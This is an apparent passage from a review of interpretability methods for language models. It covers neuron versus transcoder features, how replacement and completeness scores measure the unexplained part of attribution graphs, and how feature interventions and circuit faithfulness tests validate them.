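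Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how many of the weaker activations one examines.

A single neuron can also respond to unrelated texts because it does the same thing in each. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports practical tests in which neurons were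 about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Much of this evidence concerns strong activations, and neurons look less consistent across their full range. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a new passage activated. When the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, the model did about equally well on neurons and transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse on neurons. A neuron's weaker activations fell into several groups, each coherent but different from the others.

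Weak activations would be safe to ignore if the model barely used them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs to keep its loss within the same 2.9 per cent. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the largest Gemma model, that is about 4,600 per layer, far more than anyone could read in a graph. Goodfire's own figure rises from 7.8 to about 18 per cent of neurons kept when the count includes the shared expert that processes every token.

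The few dozen neurons per layer in Shabalin and Piotrowski's stand-in are therefore not enough to run the model almost unchanged. Their results look good because the stand-in includes a trained correction and is compared with transcoders, which also leave much out.

### A language model with known features

None of these studies can check its features against the right ones, because nobody knows what those are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model where they are known, with five layers and trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their output, so the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Descriptions of them predicted new activations with 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an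 ordinary model with the same loss.

They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every true output vector, they found the closest one in each dictionary. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and with other training methods. This supports using transcoders for circuit work, since training to imitate the layer's computation revealed more of that computation than training to reconstruct the layer's output.

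The score of 0.709 is less reassuring on its own, because it means the transcoder's features were, on average, as far from the true vectors as two directions 45 degrees apart. The transcoder could have copied the layer exactly, since it had the right form, number of features and sparsity, and its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01. Some features may have matched exactly while others missed completely, but either way the transcoder had substantially wrong parts despite its nearly perfect outputs. Transcoders for production models have much larger errors and may not have the right form.

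Korznikov and colleagues also used the testbed to show how neurons can become mixed. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which is eight times wider. Each neuron in the smaller network drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original ones. One neuron combined words for parts of the body, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. Because the researchers imposed this compression, the experiment can't establish that language models compress their concepts this way in ordinary training.

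### What an intervention can establish

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) draw on an old philosophical objection to argue that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike in every test. They compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, where researchers study one species to draw conclusions about another and rely on the similarity between them.

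Šekrst and Geld also consider the best reply, that researchers test their graphs in the original model. In the Dallas experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". A transcoder that badly misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear. They accept this but conclude that the problem is "reduced and not removed", because the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder.

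How much an intervention reduces the problem depends on where researchers make it. In Olah's example, suppose a researcher subtracts the memorising feature's output from the original layer's output on p. The result is (0, 0, 0), as the transcoder predicts, and later layers respond accordingly. The test succeeds even though the original layer has no such feature, so it shows only that later layers use the vector p.

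Lowering the first input to 0.5 reveals the error only if the researcher looks at the layer's real output. Checking whether the feature weakens is not enough, because that reading comes from the transcoder's own encoder, which will give 0.5 as predicted.

By the same reasoning, the Sacramento result is good evidence that Haiku represents the state before it produces the capital, and that later layers use this information. It is much weaker evidence about whether "Texas" is one unit in the model, several neurons that each contribute a part, or a combination that the transcoder assembled. For many purposes only the intermediate step matters, and a graph can get that right even if it gets the unit wrong. But a developer who wants to remove a feature, or monitor it on unfamiliar text, needs the unit to be right too, because a wrong unit can fail on new inputs, as Olah's transcoder did as soon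 as the input differed from the example it had memorised.

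## Scoring how much of a graph is unexplained

A graph can leave out much of the computation even if all its features correspond to real units in the model. Ameisen and colleagues use the replacement score and the completeness score to measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. Both run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means less dependence.

They describe these scores as "softer" than checking whether the replacement model predicts the same token as the original. In that test, a single error anywhere can change the predicted token, whereas an error lowers these scores only in proportion to its influence.

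### Two ways to count the errors

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens:

replacement score = token influence / (token influence + error influence)

In the earlier toy graph, the token had an influence of 0.66 and the error node 0.34, so the replacement score is 0.66.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. For every node that has inputs, it takes the share that does not come from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. For the toy graph:

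| Node | Weight | Share of inputs not from errors | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Late feature | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Early feature | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Total | 2.46 | | 2.12 |

The completeness score is 2.12 / 2.46, or about 0.86. It would be 0.90 if the average also included the token and the error node and treated them as fully explained because they have no inputs. Completeness scores from two programs are therefore comparable only if both average over the same nodes.

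Ameisen and colleagues say that the completeness score gives more "partial credit" than the replacement score. Suppose a chain of features leads from a token to the output, and each node takes 10 per cent of its input from errors. The completeness score is 0.90 however long the chain is. The replacement score shrinks with every step, to 0.59 after five steps (0.9⁵) and 0.35 after ten.

The definitions also imply an exact relation between the scores. Multiplying each node's weight by the share of its inputs that comes from errors, and adding up the results, gives the total error influence, which is 0.34 in the toy graph. The weights add up to the average number of steps from the output back to a token or error node, here 2.46. Therefore:

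completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / average path length

For the toy graph, this gives 1 − 0.34 / 2.46 = 0.86 again. If two graphs have the same replacement score, the one with longer paths has the higher completeness score, even though errors account for the same share of the output in both.

This affects the comparison between types of transcoder. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for the 18-layer research model:

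| Transcoders, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Errors account for 63 per cent of the influence in the per-layer graph and 39 per cent in the cross-layer one. By the relation above, the average path is about 2.9 steps long in the per-layer graph and 2.0 in the cross-layer one, so errors have more places to enter the per-layer graph. Reporting only the completeness score would hide most of this difference, because the two graphs score almost the same on it.

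### What moves the scores

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Each transcoder had 32,768 features per layer. The four differed mainly in how training limited the number of active features, and the paper scored them all on the same 100 prompts.

| Limit on active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
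|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and penalty (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One total for all layers and a whole training batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One total for all layers, per token | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The four designs have nearly the same completeness scores, within 0.013 of each other. The replacement scores vary more, by up to 0.040, but better reconstruction doesn't always mean a higher score. The JumpReLU transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs worst but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

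Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph with all of a model's neurons as nodes would have a replacement score of 1.0, because nothing would be missing, but nobody could read it. A replacement score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features, and comparing two dictionaries fairly requires keeping that number fixed.

Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, well above the figures for Qwen. Their models are smaller and their prompts may be easier, so their transcoders aren't necessarily better. Zhuo and colleagues used fairly hard prompts, keeping one only if the model predicted the right token with less than about 82 per cent confidence, the token was rare in ordinary text, and it had not already appeared in the prompt.

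The last condition removes cases where the model merely copies a word. It would also exclude the Aunt Sally prompt. An average over the remaining prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well graphs explain copying, which is common in real conversations about a document or a piece of code.

### The price of a readable graph

The scores so far mostly describe full graphs. To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. They give the following figures for the acronym prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

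| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness rises by 12 points when the graph grows from 27 to 55 nodes, or roughly one point for every two nodes, but by only 4 points when it grows from 137 to 236, or about one point for every 25 nodes. No threshold is an obvious place to stop. The default leaves 55 nodes to inspect, and 30 per cent of the weighted inputs to those nodes come from something the graph doesn't show.

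A pruned graph can score low because pruning removed features that supply some of the inputs, or because of the transcoder's errors. The researcher can lower the pruning cut-off to examine the removed features, but only a better transcoder will reduce the errors. Reporting the scores before and after pruning helps distinguish the two causes.

The same names can also refer to stricter measures. The glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* gives Neuronpedia's versions, which credit only the features that a researcher has grouped. Everything else counts against the score, including features that the transcoder captured well. A researcher who groups only a dozen features could get a low score even with an excellent transcoder, so a reader needs to know whether a published score describes the full graph, the pruned graph or the hand-made diagram.

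### When errors take over

The clearest example of errors making a graph useless comes from a scrambled request for password-stealing software, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The refusal features at the end of the prompt were interpretable, but tracing back from them led to a large number of error nodes.

The completeness score can stay fairly high on a graph like this. Suppose the output depends entirely on one refusal feature, which depends entirely on a second, which depends entirely on a third, and the third takes 90 per cent of its input from error nodes and 10 per cent from tokens. The replacement score is 0.10, but the completeness score is the average of 1, 1, 1 and 0.10, which is 0.775. The three fully explained nodes at the end of the computation raise the average, even though the computation's origin is almost completely unexplained.

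Ameisen and colleagues think the errors were so large because the prompt was unlike the text that the transcoder had learned from. Transcoders should also reconstruct other unusual inputs less accurately, such as rare languages, corrupted files or attacks on a model's safeguards, which would increase the error nodes and lower the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues both averaged their scores over ordinary text like the training data, so their averages are probably too high for the prompts that a safety team would most want to trace. However, this failure shows up in a prompt's own score, which is more useful than any average for flagging prompts on which the method performs poorly. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores partly for this purpose.

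Longer inputs don't always lower the scores. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) built graphs of whole conversations in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Their sparse autoencoders describe the model's average state over a turn, so each node covers a whole message instead of one token. Both scores rose as the conversations got longer, but they did not establish why.

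They also tested the edges by nudging a source feature and measuring how much the target feature changed. Across conversations of two, four and six turns, the edges predicted these changes less well as the length increased, even though the graphs of longer conversations scored as more complete.

### What a high score leaves open

The scores describe the local replacement model, so they can't be used to detect a transcoder that produces the right output by the wrong steps. In Olah's example of a memorised input, the error node would be empty and the memorising feature would count as a complete explanation, although the original layer has no such unit. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries improved both scores, but the largest ones showed signs of being slightly less faithful to the original model.

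The scores also don't penalise a graph for leaving attention unexplained. If a model answers by copying a word, its graph could score highly without showing why the model chose that word. Inactive features don't appear in the graph either, even if the answer depended on something suppressing them.

Ignoring the sign of each edge causes a different problem. Suppose one feature contributes +5 to a target, another contributes −5, and an error node contributes +1. The two features cancel, so the target's net input of 1 comes entirely from the error. But the scores use absolute values, so the features account for 10 of the 11 units of input, and the target counts as 91 per cent explained. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative that sets negative edges to zero. Here it would still give 83 per cent, because the +5 would count in full without the −5 that offsets it.

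Neither score depends on what the features mean, so a researcher could shuffle all the labels in a graph without changing the scores. Ameisen and colleagues describe the gap between their labels and what the features represent as another major source of error, and say the labels are usually too coarse.

Their work on arithmetic shows how easily this happens. They could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which is impossible for a feature about refusals, for example. They found many mistakes in the labels they had given features based on ordinary text. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so it would not respond to 7 + 8.

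Ameisen and colleagues say they don't treat the scores as quantities to optimise. That seems right, because a team could raise them by allowing more active features or testing on easier prompts, without understanding the model any better. A low replacement score is stronger evidence than a high one, because it shows that much of the influence comes from sources the graph doesn't explain. A high score rules out only that problem.

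### Checking the sum instead

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses a measure that keeps the signs of the edges. It traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], an image model that turns noise into a picture over a few steps. Each graph explains the input to one transcoder feature, such as a feature for cats' eyes, at one position and one step. As in language models, the signed edges in the full graph add up exactly to that input, apart from a constant. Dropping edges can change the sum, and the resulting difference from the input, called the conservation residual, measures how much the smaller graph has lost. In the example with edges of +5, −5 and +1, the full sum is 1. Dropping the −5 edge changes it to 6, and the residual of 5 shows that something important is missing. Dropping both large edges leaves the sum at 1, so the residual is zero despite the loss.

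With default settings, pruning left Mazur and colleagues with about 2.4 times fewer nodes and ten times fewer edges, and raised the average relative error in the sum by about 4 percentage points. This figure measures something different from the drop caused by pruning in language models, so the two can't be compared directly, even though this one looks much better. Mazur and colleagues include the transcoder's error nodes in the sum and never prune them. If all of a feature's input came from error nodes, the residual would be zero, which is a perfect result, but the replacement score would also be zero, which is the worst possible score.

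They also limit each graph to 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 chip. They put any features they haven't traced by then into another kind of error node, which preserves almost all of the sum but hides which features contributed to it. The residual therefore shows whether the graph's contributions add up to the total, while the replacement score shows how much of that total comes from interpretable sources.

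Keeping the signs doesn't remove every cancellation either. An image graph can have more than 10,000 nodes, because the same feature may be active at many positions in the picture. To make the graph readable, Mazur and colleagues merge each feature's nodes into one and add up their edges. This preserves the total, but a feature that contributes +3 from one part of the picture and −3 from another ends up with an edge of zero.

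## Testing a graph by changing features in the real model

An attribution graph remains a hypothesis, even if it scores well, until researchers change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues fix their feature labels and supernodes (groups of features treated as one) before measuring any effects, so that they can't regroup the features afterwards to fit the results.

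### Changing a feature without counting it twice

The original model has no transcoder features to switch off, so researchers change what its MLP layers write instead. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and MLP outputs, and use the transcoder to compute each feature's activation.
2. They choose a feature, a range of layers and a multiplier M, known as the steering factor. An M of 0 removes the feature, and an M of −1 reverses it.
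3. In every layer of the range, they replace the recorded MLP output with a modified one and hold it there.
4. They let the later MLP layers respond as usual, but keep the attention patterns at their recorded values.

The modified output at layer ℓ is:

new output(ℓ) = recorded output(ℓ) + (M − 1) × a × d(ℓ)

Here a is the feature's activation and d(ℓ) is the decoder vector it uses to write to layer ℓ. If a is 3 and M is −1, the researchers subtract six times the decoder vector. Half of that removes the feature, and the other half pushes the same distance in the opposite direction.

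Adding decoder vectors layer by layer while the model runs is simpler than constrained patching, but it can count the effect of a cross-layer feature twice. Suppose the MLP at layer 4 writes one unit of a "Texas" signal, and the MLP at layer 5 reads it and writes a second unit. One cross-layer feature can represent both, with one unit in its decoder vector for each layer, so adding the feature to another prompt should add two units. If the model runs freely, the unit added at layer 4 makes the layer 5 MLP write a second unit, and the researcher then adds a third at layer 5. Constrained patching holds the layer 5 MLP's output at its recorded value plus one unit, which keeps the total at two.

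However, the original model can respond only after the range ends, so an experiment whose range covers every layer tests nothing. Ending the range earlier leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers.

The graph gives some guidance on where to end the range of layers. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" promote "DAG" mainly through other features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before the range reached layer 13, then shrink as the range included more of the layers that carry the effect.

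Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, a variant that lets features inside the patched range of layers respond to the change. After changing a feature, they recompute the transcoder features that read from the next layer, and repeat this to the end of the range. They then put the resulting residual stream back into the original model. This includes indirect effects within the range, but only as the replacement model computes them, and errors can build up because each layer adds another round of encoding and decoding. They prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph because it changes less at once.

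### Which results are real tests

Some results that appear to confirm a graph are almost guaranteed by how the test is set up. Suppose that in a graph feature A activates feature B, and the edge from A contributes 3 to B's total input of 5. Removing A removes exactly the vector that produced the 3, and frozen attention carries this change to B's position just as the graph assumes. When the researcher then measures B's input with the transcoder's own encoder, the result would be 2 even if the original model contained nothing like B.

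Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the range ends at the layer where B reads. The effect on C is the real test, because C weakens as predicted only if the original MLP layers between B and C respond to the missing vector as the transcoder does.

Lindsey and colleagues note that effects beyond the range can differ from the prediction, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect or because a chain of several steps doesn't exist in the original model. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on the transcoder's encoder. Part of an output change can still be automatic, because a feature's direct edge to the output is also linear. The total change also depends on how all the later MLP layers respond, so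 it is most informative when the feature acts mainly through other features.

Freezing attention also makes the test easier to pass. Suppressing a feature could change which tokens the attention heads attend to, but freezing prevents this, so a graph can pass even if the same change would have a different effect in a model running normally.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt, one branch runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to features for naming a capital. Both branches lead to the features that promote "Austin".

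Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "Austin" features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and for "Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The unchanged groups are informative because general damage would probably have weakened both branches. The outputs also fit the graph, since the model still named state capitals without "Dallas" but gave words that weren't capitals without the features for naming one.

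To make the model answer "Sacramento", the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features. They took these from a second graph with the same structure, built for the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas. Similar swaps worked for other places, but those that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit this circuit less well.

The swap is better evidence than suppression. Many kinds of disturbance could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer with the capital of the state the researchers had chosen. Šekrst and Geld's point that a wrong explanation would tend to fail such a test therefore holds for the Sacramento result. It doesn't hold for the suppression result, because a wrong explanation could also have predicted that suppressing "Dallas" would weaken "Texas".

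In an experiment on the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph was enough to predict which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. The graph has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6 of 36, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

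### How well graphs predict effects in general

Case studies are a selected sample, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence, summed over all paths, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and its activation was the worst predictor. This supports pruning graphs by influence rather than by activation.

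They then compared pairs of features, again averaging over 20 prompts. For each pair, they measured the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph, and how much the later feature's activation changed when they ablated the earlier one. The Spearman correlation between the two measurements was 0.72, where 1 means they rank the pairs identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated, so the graphs ranked the effects fairly well. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse.

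The figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers always patched from the layer where the earlier feature reads to two layers above it. This guaranteed the direct effects on later features that read within that range, so some of the agreement is built in. They also ignored the sign of each change, because influence has no sign. And a rank correlation can't show whether the sizes of the changes were right.

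A third check compared the two models' internal states. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the 18-layer original, froze attention in both, and measured the effects on the residual stream in later layers. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size at that angle would have a normalised squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the figures are consistent with effects of similar size in somewhat different directions.

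The disagreement grew in later layers. The directions diverged gradually, while the sizes eventually differed enormously, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the difference in size, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders did about equally well on direction. Their error was lower one layer after the change but grew slightly faster over several layers with the largest dictionaries.

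The researchers acknowledge that these results are hard to reconcile with the successful case studies. The replacement model is least reliable after several steps, which is when the effects that provide a real test appear. The researchers conclude that their circuits may be accurate only "at a very coarse level". That was enough for the Dallas experiment, which required the right state and the right capital but no particular activation values.

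### Strong pushes, chosen settings and whole groups

Ameisen and colleagues also call their validation "very coarse". They often set features to negative multiples of their activations, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and change several features together, all of which make the validation more likely to succeed.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) used Gemma 2 2B to extend the Dallas swap to all 50 US states and to similar questions about books, products and paintings. They suppressed features for the original item, amplified those for the target, and left attention free to change. As controls, they used random features matched to the labelled ones in number and layer. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the target answer.

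The fixed setting in this table changes all three groups of features, such as those for the city, the state and the capital, and amplifies the target's features to 20 times their original activation. For the best settings, the researchers chose the most successful combination of groups for each pair and, if that combination failed, searched for a better strength.

| Answer | Pairs | Labelled features, fixed setting | Labelled features, best settings | Random features, best settings |
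|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 2,450 | 31.5% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 5.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painter's first name | 90 | 3.3% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing the settings separately for each pair more than doubled the success rate for state capitals. It also helped random features, which rose from 1.5 to 7.6 per cent on company founders when the researchers searched for the best strength. A success rate after such a search therefore means little without a control that gets a similar search. The search for random features had slightly fewer options, with three random sets rather than seven combinations of groups, but this can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.7 and 72.8 per cent. Selection exaggerated an effect that was already there for state capitals, while the fixed setting would have hidden the effect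 almost completely on books.

Strong interventions can also put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. Feature activations are never negative in a normal run, but the test on the acronym prompt required a negative value. Reversing the one feature that promotes A as the second letter barely affected the answer, and an effect appeared only when the feature was set to −5 times its usual value. Ameisen and colleagues reply that an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, so a stronger one makes up for what is missed. Constrained patching, for example, leaves out what a feature writes to layers after the patched range.

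Birardi and Paulo found that very strong interventions worked less well than moderate ones, which suggests that force alone does not explain the successes. Most of the successes in their strength search came at around 2.4 or 6.9 times the original activation. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 turned none of the 80 near misses they tried into successes, and made existing successes worse. In a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, a factor of 5 succeeded, but a factor of 20 made the model begin its answer with a fragment of computer code. The useful range seems limited, but researchers still find it by trial and error.

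If several features do the same job, suppressing one may have little effect, so it is reasonable to change the whole group. But a successful result for the group doesn't show that each member belongs in it. Anthropic gave a simple example in a preliminary note of May 2026. Two features with very similar descriptions, both related to green, were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for a different question, about the code for green on web pages. Suppressing the two together would have appeared to confirm that both contributed to the answer about grass.

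The usual descriptions are a poor guide to which feature matters. The note's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 meant the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most activate each feature, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. That is still weak, so researchers need to test individual features as well as groups.

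### What to fix before the test

A stricter test would predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. Ameisen and colleagues would ideally like to predict how changing any feature, at any layer, affects any other feature. For example, a researcher could use the local replacement model to calculate that the logit for "Austin" should fall by 2, and record this prediction before running the original model. A fall of only 0.2 would then count against the graph, even though it would pass a test of direction alone.

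The researcher would also choose the layers and steering factor in advance, using separate prompts from the final test. Birardi and Paulo fixed their rules for grouping features before the swaps, but not the strength or the combination of groups. When they changed only the state and capital groups for every pair, without adjusting anything for individual pairs, the swaps succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time. That is a better estimate of the success rate on a new pair than 72.8 per cent, but it is still optimistic because they identified the best combination from the same data. The best combination depended mostly on the target state, so a researcher could choose it using some starting states and test it on the others.

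Controls need to match the tested features in more than just number. In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but rarely produced the intended answer. A drop in the probability of "Austin", even a large one, is therefore weak evidence for a graph on its own.

Birardi and Paulo also tested features chosen only for their high influence, regardless of meaning. These succeeded in at most 6 of the 49 swaps from other states into Texas, even with about 100 features per swap. Birardi and Paulo's automatic groups succeeded in 40, and groups that used human labels for the Texas features succeeded in 38. Influence can thus predict how much a feature matters without labels, but labels are needed to claim what the feature contributes.

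The researcher would also reserve some prompts for the final test. In their memory study, Mao and colleagues selected features on 70 per cent of their prompts and tested them on the remaining 30 per cent. They allowed at most ten features and compared them with random features from the same layers. Using the same rules on Gemma 3 1B, they measured a causal effect of 0.27 for deciding what to do with a stored fact, but only 0.06 for extracting a fact and 0.05 for answering from memory. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the last two scores rose to 0.29 and 0.33. The low scores make the high ones more credible because they show that the procedure doesn't find a circuit in every case.

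A failed intervention can also show which label is wrong. In one swap, Birardi and Paulo amplified features they had labelled as the company Oculus, expecting the model to name the company's founder, Palmer Luckey. Instead, the model began to favour "Rift", the name of the company's headset, so they concluded that the features represented the product rather than the company. They would have missed this error if they had measured only whether the original answer disappeared.

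## Testing whether a circuit is enough on its own

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" when researchers swapped its "Texas" features for "California" ones, but the rest of the model was still running. The result therefore shows that those features matter, but not that the parts in the graph could produce the answer by themselves. In a sufficiency test, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else and compare the output with the intact model's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two outputs match. This differs from mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether a transcoder works by the same steps as the layer it approximates.

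Most of the evidence about this test comes from circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in smaller models.

### What the score measures

Wang and colleagues tested their Mary and John circuit by measuring how much of the model's logit difference survived. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the formula:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference of the circuit alone) / (logit difference of the full model)

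If the full model scores "Mary" 4.0 higher than "John" and the circuit alone scores it 3.0 higher, the circuit's faithfulness is 75 per cent.

The score can also exceed 100 per cent. If the circuit leaves out heads that suppress the correct answer, its logit difference might be 5.0, which gives 125 per cent. That circuit is as far from the model as the one that scored 75. Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose the full model's difference is 4.0 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 7.0 on one and 1.0 on the other. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100 per cent despite being wrong by 3.0 on both prompts. KL divergence avoids both problems because it is positive whenever the two output distributions differ, whether the circuit's logit difference is too high or too low.

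### Choosing what to put in place of the rest

The score also depends on what replaces the ablated parts. Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which takes the replacement values from one other prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names.

The choice of replacement values determines how much the circuit has to compute. Values taken from sentences with the same template still carry the grammar, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. If the values are zeros, the circuit has to supply the grammar as well. A resampled value can also introduce a wrong answer, for instance when a head outside the circuit copies a name from the prompt the value came from.

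Miller and colleagues list five more choices, including the size of the components, the token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. Replacing a node's output affects every later component, whereas replacing an edge affects only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so their score is weak evidence for the connections they drew.

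Researchers also choose the direction of the test. They can run the normal prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore the normal values inside it. The second version is more lenient because the restored signal can travel through connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same combination of choices. When they retested published circuits, seemingly minor changes in the method often produced very different scores. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a full description of the method.

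Causal scrubbing is stricter and treats every path from input to output separately, so researchers can ablate one path without disturbing another that shares some of its components. The method is usually impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace the single score with three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remainder's performance still depends statistically on the full model's, which would mean that relevant information remained outside the circuit. The minimality test checks whether any edges can be removed from the circuit without significantly changing performance, and corrects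 for testing many edges. The equivalence test alone would not detect the errors of +3.0 and −3.0 in the earlier example, because the circuit and the model each outperform the other once.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits as well as to judge a finished one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. They compared the faithfulness and behaviour of pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They measured faithfulness as the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, where lower is better, and behaviour as how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts. For one task about years, they instead measured behaviour as how often the circuit gave a valid answer. They called a pair misranked if the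 circuit with better faithfulness had worse behaviour.

They ran four automatic search methods on four tasks already traced by hand in GPT-2 small and an even smaller model. Besides ACDC and attribution patching, they used EAP-IG, which refines attribution patching by averaging slopes along a path between two inputs, and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. The table shows the share of pairs misranked by faithfulness for each kind of replacement value.

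| Search method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Random guessing would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness under zero ablation was not much better than chance. But no replacement value was the safest in every comparison. When Geng and colleagues compared the published Mary and John circuit with edited versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9 per cent of pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9 per cent.

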